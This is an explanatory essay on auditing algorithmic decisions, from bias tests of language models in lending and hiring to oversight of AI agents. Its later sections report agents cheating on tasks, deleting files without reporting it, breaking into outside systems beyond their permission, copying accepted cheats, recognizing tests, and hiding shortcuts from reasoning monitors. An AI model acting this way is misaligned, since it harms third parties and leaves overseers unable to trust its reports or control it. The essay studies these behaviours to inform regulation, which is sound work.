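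In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

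The auditor also has to repeat the measurement, because firms retrain their models and their applicants change. Meta had to report every four months. But repeated testing produces more false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a fair lender has a 46 percent chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly tests. After a single failure, the auditor should therefore test a larger sample before any penalty. The auditor should publish every result, including the size of the gaps, so that a firm can't hide its worst cases behind a pass rate.

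Finally, failing must cost the firm something, or the audit may become defensive paperwork, like some of the memos that lenders wrote for examiners. An employer that broke New York's law every day for a year would owe at most $547,500, if each day counted as one violation. The city found one problem where the comptroller found at least 17. If an employer's chance of being caught were 1 in 17, its expected fine would be about $32,000. A discrimination lawsuit could easily cost more, which would make hiding a bad result cheaper than disclosing it.

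A regulator could reverse this by making the penalty for a missing audit larger than the likely cost of a bad one. It could also give some legal protection to firms that publish a bad result and fix the problem promptly. That protection would have to be narrow, or people the tool had already turned away might lose their right to sue.

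## Do the same tests work on language models that screen people?

A firm can paste a résumé or a loan application into a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask for a recommendation. The model takes in text and returns text, whereas a credit-scoring model takes in numbers and returns a score. The firm writes the prompt (the instructions and data that the model receives) but usually rents the model from another company, and neither company can write down the decision rule. An auditor can still compare approval rates between groups, as with any other system. She can also run a matched-pair test, which is unusually easy with language models.

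### The matched-pair test

The auditor makes two copies of a file that differ only in a signal of the applicant's group, such as the name. She submits both, records the decisions, and repeats this with many files. Suppose she does this with 1,000 loan applications, using a typically White name on one copy and a typically Black name on the other.

| | Approved with Black name | Refused with Black name |
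|---|---|---|
| Approved with White name | 570 | 30 |
| Refused with White name | 12 | 388 |

The model approves 60 percent of the files with White names and 58.2 percent of the same files with Black names. Only the 42 pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. If names made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

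χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (|30 − 12| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 6.9

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that favor each name. A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the auditor had compared 1,000 White applicants with 1,000 different Black applicants and found the same approval rates as in the paired test, the z-score would have been only 0.8. Pairing makes a small gap easier to detect because it removes the differences between files.

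Swapping names also avoids two problems of ordinary disparity tests. The auditor chooses the names, so she doesn't have to estimate anyone's race. Because both copies describe the same borrower, differences in default rates between groups can't explain the result.

But the test detects only the effect of the signal she changed. A model that ignored names and rejected everyone with a short credit history would pass, even if that rule shut out creditworthy people in one group far more often than in others. So a regulator also needs results for real applicants.

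The choice of names matters too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports no gap that survived statistical correction in four models given six medical cases. The one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. The paper recommends using several names per group and submitting the same file twice to measure how often decisions change, since many models generate text partly at random.

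An auditor can send a language model thousands of paired applications, and the model retains nothing from one request to the next. She still needs many different applications, because repeating one a thousand times shows only how the model treats that one.

### Hiring

Economists have long sent matched résumés to employers, and the results give a human baseline for language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, cite a field experiment at 108 large US companies in which the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants. They gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job postings.

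GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, favored White names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

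An auditor who assumed that language models copy human recruiters' bias would now look for a gap in the wrong direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies reversed the bias when they changed how they train models to behave, though their test can't confirm it. Favoring Black or female candidates over equally qualified others is still unequal treatment.

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compares 12 models and finds that recent ones showed less bias by race and sex, but that bias by educational background persisted. Education can be a legitimate reason to hire someone, but it can also be a proxy, as Massachusetts alleged when it objected to Earnest's use of college default rates.

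Gao and colleagues used short prompts and asked for one-word answers. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can pass such a test and fail a more realistic one. They told several models not to discriminate, and with simple prompts the racial gaps nearly disappeared. Then they added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

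Asking those three models to reason before answering removed the gap. The gap came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, although that test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The models are no longer current, so the sizes of the gaps may be out of date. But the experiment shows why an auditor should use the employer's exact prompt, and why two employers that rent the same model may need separate audits.

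One remedy did work with the realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's internal activity on text about Black and White people, and about men and women, to find the patterns that distinguished the groups. During each hiring decision, they moved the activity on those patterns to the midpoint between the groups. In four models with downloadable weights, this kept gaps below 2.5 points and usually below 1. It also worked when the only signal of race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer can't use this method on a rented model unless the provider gives access to the model's internals.

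### Lending and insurance

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) changed applicants' neighborhoods instead of their names. The study used 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Four small language models judged each application twice, once with its own neighborhood's relative income and minority share, and once with the figures for a mostly White neighborhood that had a similar relative income and was in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

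Three of the four models refused the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of that model adapted for finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York State, but 34.0 percent of the same applications with a White neighborhood's figures.

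Prompts meant to reduce bias did not work reliably. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap to 5.6 points, but the same instruction raised Qwen's to 4.6. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1, and reminding Qwen to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised its gap to 6.8.

These gaps probably overstate what a careful lender would see. The prompt stated the share of minority residents, which a lender could leave out, and it contained no credit score, so the models had little other information to use. The researchers also used a prompt format that most of the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the instructions against bias. Lenders are more likely to use larger commercial models, which the study didn't test.

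*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them larger, on 2,500 invented loan applications, looking for preferences that the models' written reasoning mostly left out. Five models favored women, by 1.7 to 2.8 points in the main comparison. Two versions of Google's Gemma model also favored applications in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

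An auditor might not think to test whether an application's tone affects the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read sample applications and suggest characteristics that might matter, then tested each suggestion with matched pairs. To check the method, they planted 40 hidden biases in a model, and the method found 34 of them. It can still miss characteristics that neither people nor the language model suggest.

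A model that produces fair results in a test may also have biases that have not yet affected its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested mortgage decisions with 1,500 pairs of prompts using Black and White names, and reported that the models decided fairly but still had racial bias in their internal workings. If such bias can affect decisions when the prompt changes, as the hiring results suggest, passing one audit is weak evidence that a model will keep treating applicants fairly.

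There is much less evidence about insurance. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025), which presents a set of tests for insurance language models, lists biased underwriting and claims decisions among three common weaknesses. But it attributes the biased decisions to difficulty connecting business rules with customers' needs, so it offers little evidence about race or sex. An insurer could run matched pairs on its own model as easily as a lender could.

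### Audits that go out of date

Unlike a firm that builds and updates its own scorecard, a firm that rents a language model may not know when the model has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. Facchini had models from five providers act as startup investors, choosing whether to fund a company and with how much money, and changed only the founder's name and university.

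Of the four models in the first audit, in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Their providers had retired two others, and the service hosting the fourth had withdrawn it. Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts under the same version name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The test can't show what OpenAI had changed, if anything, and Facchini had not recorded which version answered the original requests.

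The replacement models also favored elite universities, but by different amounts. An old audit may therefore still show what to look for, even when its figures no longer apply.

Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of model changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than promised. Google released one model on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 was sending requests for it to a successor. An annual audit like New York's could therefore be out of date for most of the year. Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. A firm can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

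Matched-pair tests are cheap enough to rerun every week. The regulator should keep some of the test files secret, because otherwise a provider could train its model to pass them.

Many firms can also share one model, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm may be wrongly rejected by all of them. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all five has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being wrongly rejected everywhere. If all five use the same model with the same prompt, and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 5.

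If five employers use the same screening software, a regulator can question one company instead of five. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Can the model just state its rule?

A language model can explain its recommendation in plain English. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that reasoning reliably showed what caused a decision, a regulator could read it instead of inferring the rule from thousands of results.

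In hiring and lending, a model's written reasoning often leaves out a cause of its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The written reasoning never mentioned either. They suggest that reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to reach an answer. Résumé decisions are easier to rationalize because almost any candidate has some strengths and some weaknesses.

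Arcuschin and colleagues found the same problem in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file said they belonged to a minority religion. In its reasoning for one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one copy and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. When the decisions in a pair differed, the model cited religion as a factor in its reasoning only 12.4 percent of the time.

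Models differ in how often their reasoning mentions a person's characteristics. One characteristic related to race appeared in the reasoning in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But a mention of race doesn't show that race affected the decision. In loan cases, for example, Grok's reasoning sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant.

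The short reasons that would go into a denial notice are no more dependable. In the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues, the finance model cited credit history in 52.6 percent of denials for Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9 percent for the same applicants with a White neighborhood, although the prompt contained no credit history. Mistral-7B denied both versions of the applications at almost the same rate, so an audit of decisions alone would have found little. Yet when it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason 51.3 percent of the time for the Hispanic neighborhood and 7.7 percent for the White one. Applicants can't correct or dispute a reason like that, and instructions against bias made this disparity more common.

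Regulators might respond by penalizing firms whose models give improper reasons, but a training run at Google suggests how that could go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

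*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent during the run, so the model had not become more honest in its work. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any model that Google released, and nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore catch much of this behavior, as long as nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look clean.

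A lender fined whenever its model's reasoning mentioned a neighborhood would have a similar incentive to remove the words without changing the decisions. A regulator would do better to treat each stated reason as a claim to test. If a model rejects 200 applicants and the stated reason is debt, an auditor can lower the debts in each file and run the model again. If only 40 decisions change, debt alone didn't decide most of the cases. She can then restore the debts and change something the reasoning never mentioned, such as the neighborhood.

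## What carries over to autonomous AI agents?

A language model that screens loan applications answers the same kind of question thousands of times, and an auditor can change one fact in an application and ask again. An AI agent pursues a task through many actions that it chooses itself. If a firm asks an agent to speed up a program, the agent might read files, run commands, search the web and delete anything that seems to be in the way, and it may act differently if given the same task again.

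Outcome oversight of lenders, insurers and advertisers has relied on four conditions:

- The firm made many similar decisions, so an auditor could compare them.
- Someone could measure the harm, for example as a gap in approval rates.
- People could tolerate the harm until a regulator found it.
- The system didn't behave differently because someone was testing it.

AI agents strain all four, but for common kinds of misbehavior the old methods still work fairly well.

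### Comparing agents on the same tasks

A developer can copy an agent, give every copy the same task and keep a transcript of each step. Regulators could never run this kind of test on human loan officers, who can't be copied.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of every variant. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models, with some results taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато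 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too wide to be due to chance. A firm choosing an agent can use these figures without knowing why one model cheats more than another, just as an examiner can compare two lenders' approval rates. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

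The averages are less informative about any particular job. A model could average 0.8 percent by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Five repeats of a single variant are also too few to rule out frequent cheating, since an agent that cheats 45 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of not cheating in any of them.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one decision. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. It then does harm in about 2 percent of its tasks, so it looks very safe to an auditor who counts steps but fairly unsafe to one who counts tasks.

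### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure?

People who oversee lending look for faults that affect several percent of applicants, and a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand people is often enough to find them. But some of the failures people fear from AI agents would matter even if they were extremely rare.

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each task. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen no failures can work out how high p could be before a clean record would be a fluke with a chance of only 5 percent:

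(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in n trials can be 95 percent confident that the agent's failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, she can be 95 percent confident that the agent fails on no more than 1 percent of tasks. To support a limit of one in a million, she needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, she needs about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim.

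A one-in-a-million failure isn't negligible for a popular product. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, it would happen ten times a day.

The testing could also take a long time. If each trial lasted ten hours, 3 million trials would take 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years. Ten thousand copies running at once could finish in 125 days, but the developer may have replaced the model by then.

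In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one incident per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 percent chance of including one.

But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), all the incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a setup error had left the model connected to the internet. When Anthropic recreated the most serious case in a simulation, the model involved acted harmfully in most runs. A failure that is rare across all tasks can therefore be common in one unusual situation.

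The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face. Three million clean runs of everyday office work would not show how the agent behaves in a situation that never came up. Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise with this combination of features, so running its existing tests more often would not have helped.

### Can anyone tell when an agent has misbehaved?

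Lenders record when they refuse a loan, but deciding whether an agent cheated often means judging a long transcript. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security exercises under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 transcripts audited. Under the ordinary instructions, models cheated in 37.1 percent of the passes, for example by looking up a published solution. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of one benchmark's logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs in another study.

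These audits covered different models and counted different things, so some of the difference may be real, but it is large enough to suggest that the earlier audits missed a lot. The models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so a buyer who looked only at the pass rate would overestimate their performance by nearly 60 percent.

The strictest instructions, which warned of automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under these instructions.

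Organizations that measure cheating acknowledge that they undercount it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read the transcripts and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case its software flagged, which removes false alarms but can't recover the cases the software missed. Missed cases also make rare failures harder to rule out. If a monitor catches only 60 percent of failures, the auditor needs 5 million clean trials instead of 3 million.

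*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one, so it doesn't rely on a judge. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but an agent that found a different way to cheat could still go unnoticed.

### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

The rule of three also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful for agents that work in teams and read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The agent could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or violate its instructions by writing code that fooled the test.

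Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when they worked alone, and 94 percent cheated when the team's shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

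Catching a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. This is a problem for enforcement after the fact, which relies on punishing one violation to discourage the next.

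Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the earlier cheat, compared with 82 percent if it showed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating reached 30 percent after a few rounds without warnings, but 12 percent when honest agents posted them.

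Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheating also didn't always last. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

Even so, an auditor who tested that first model alone would report a rate of 7 percent and miss what happens in a team. She should test agents in the arrangement that the firm actually uses, and count arrangements instead of agents. A million clean runs by agents in networks of 256 amount to only about 3,900 clean networks. If one agent's cheating could spread through its whole network, she can use the rule of three to claim only that at most about 1 network in 1,300 will go wrong.

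### When the agent notices the test

A language-model agent may detect from its surroundings that it is being tested, even if no one planned for it to. A scorecard has no way to detect an examiner's test, and Volkswagen's engine software recognized emissions tests because engineers had programmed it to.

An audit can badly underestimate an agent's failure rate if the agent behaves even slightly differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent fails once in 200 real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 95 percent of tests. If an auditor runs 3,000 trials, only the 150 that the agent doesn't recognize can reveal a failure. She has a 47 percent chance of seeing no failures, in which case she would put the failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, a fifth of the true rate. If the agent behaved the same way in tests as in real tasks, she would almost certainly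 see at least one failure.

Anthropic's audits before release found no sign of misbehavior as serious as that in the incidents. When the company later tested newer models in a simulation of the worst incident, they acted harmfully much less often than the original model, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better if they thought the situation was real, or they might have recognized the simulation. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real settings. It also found that the model from the worst incident was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

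A model can do damage even when it believes it is in a test. In the original incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, but the systems it entered belonged to real organizations.

One answer is to sample real work without notice, as an auditor might do with a lender. This is easier with agents because their transcripts already exist, but a person or an automated system still has to read them. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. A newer kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the worst incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

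### Which harms can wait until someone finds them?

A borrower who paid too much interest can get her money back. Much of what agents do wrong can be repaired too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent (121 reports) severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the people who post them aren't a random sample of users.

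The faster agents work, the more harm they can do before anyone discovers it. Suppose a service's agents carry out a million tasks a day, one task in 100,000 goes wrong, and a regulator checks once a month. About 300 tasks will go wrong between checks. If each failure cost a customer $500, the company could repay the $150,000. But if three of the failures had each shut down a hospital's computers, a refund would do little to help the patients.

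Examiners could also miss some failures because an agent has tampered with its monitoring. A lender's biased model leaves a record of refusals that an examiner can find the next year, but such an agent might leave no comparable record. Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception, studies whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors.

### Evaluators inside the company

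Testing a finished model misses problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and that many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. The paper's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

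Bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that precedent when he committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving that access.

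*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

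OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and lists four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their controls. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

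In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot program falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the program as much more restrictive than promised. However, Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits of its access, which should help readers judge a favorable report.

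These evaluators resemble bank examiners in what they can see but not in what they can do. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time, it has too few people, and some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself discloses. The lack of authority seems the most serious of these objections, since METR can only publish, while bank examiners can order corrections.

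Funding is less of a threat to METR's independence than to that of some other evaluators. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The pollution audits in Gujarat, where auditors paid from a central fund reported more truthfully, support that view. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

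Some early evidence suggests that outside scrutiny finds faults. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the transcripts only while assembling records to share with METR.

METR's published work shows the value of this access and its limits. In October 2026 it released *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

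An outcome audit would have missed this distinction, because a model that is incapable of harm has the same clean record as one whose safeguards work. If a model's record is clean only because it was incapable of harm, that record is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. A regulator relying on it would need a new assessment each time the model improved.

A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bank examinations are also confidential, but bank examiners can act on evidence that is withheld from the public.

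### Incident reports

Reports of misbehaving agents, like complaints about credit, are limited to what people notice. Of the incidents in Reward Hacking in the Wild, 17.2 percent involved a destructive action and only 1.2 percent involved tampering with tests. This difference may reflect what users notice more than what agents do, since a missing folder is easy to spot, but few people would notice a doctored test that passes. The collection also can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehavior, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

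An incident report about an AI agent can help more people than a complaint about a credit file. An error in a credit file affects only the person it describes, but thousands of firms may be using copies of the same agent, so a failure at one firm could also happen at the others.

The transcript also lets an investigator rerun the case with one fact changed, much as an auditor can rerun a loan application. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. One model was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that it had no permission. Another continued despite clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. The two incidents might look alike in a database, but a reminder about permission could prevent the first and might do little about the second.

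This work also corrected Anthropic's first account, which had suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Outsiders would often need similar access to reach such conclusions. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions that an independent investigation of an incident should answer and the access it might need. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four of its incidents, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. But a company that expected embarrassing findings might refuse such an investigation.

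### Liability

A lawsuit doesn't depend on the company's consent. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the claim.

Foreseeability could be hard to argue about when nobody can state the agent's decision rule. OpenAI might say that nobody could have predicted what these particular agents would do. The state can answer that a company can know an agent with weak safeguards may do damage without predicting the exact action.

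The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would settle part of this by statute. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would address some of the objections to METR's role. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

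Liability works best when the company can pay for the harm. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so removing the risk is worth up to that much to society. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers would also struggle to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.

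### Judge agents by results, or demand proof first?

Like regulators of credit models, people who would regulate AI by results and liability start from the fact that officials can't write good rules for a process nobody can describe. They argue that the developer knows its agents best, so it should choose the precautions and pay when they fail. Cofone and Strandburg's scheme, which covers AI agents, also starts from results. Supporters can also point out that approval in advance has to rest on some test, and that Anthropic got no warning from its own audits before release. An agency using similar tests might well have approved the same models.

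People who want approval or proof in advance answer that this reasoning works only for repairable harms. If a failure could kill many people, nobody can wait for the data, and no court could order adequate compensation. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another of the bills that Transformer describes, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. On this view, an agent should be delayed if it is hard to prove safe. Anthropic partly agrees. One reason it gives for supporting a coordinated slowing of AI development is that tests that predict real behavior are hard to build.

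Supporters of requiring proof sometimes understate how hard it would be to provide. If the standard allowed at most one catastrophic failure per million tasks, a developer would need about 3 million realistic trials without such a failure, in which the agent didn't recognize that it was being tested, and a new set of trials for each new model. Hardly any agent could qualify on that evidence alone. A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or rely on arguments about what the agent is capable of, as METR did.

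Regulators can learn from incidents and tighten the rules in time if small failures come before severe ones and resemble them. Anthropic's incidents offer some evidence of this pattern, since the company had described milder forms of the same behavior in earlier reports on its models. But even after seeing those warning signs, Anthropic had not expected anything so serious.

The two sides could accept different rules for different agents. When an agent that sorts invoices makes an error, a customer will notice and the developer can pay for the damage, so it may be enough to check results and hold the developer liable. For an agent that can reach outside systems, a regulator could require the developer to show in advance that the agent's access is limited. That limit is much easier to check than the agent's intentions, because an inspector can test whether a connection is closed without knowing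 what the agent would do if it were open. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as everyone involved had assumed they were.
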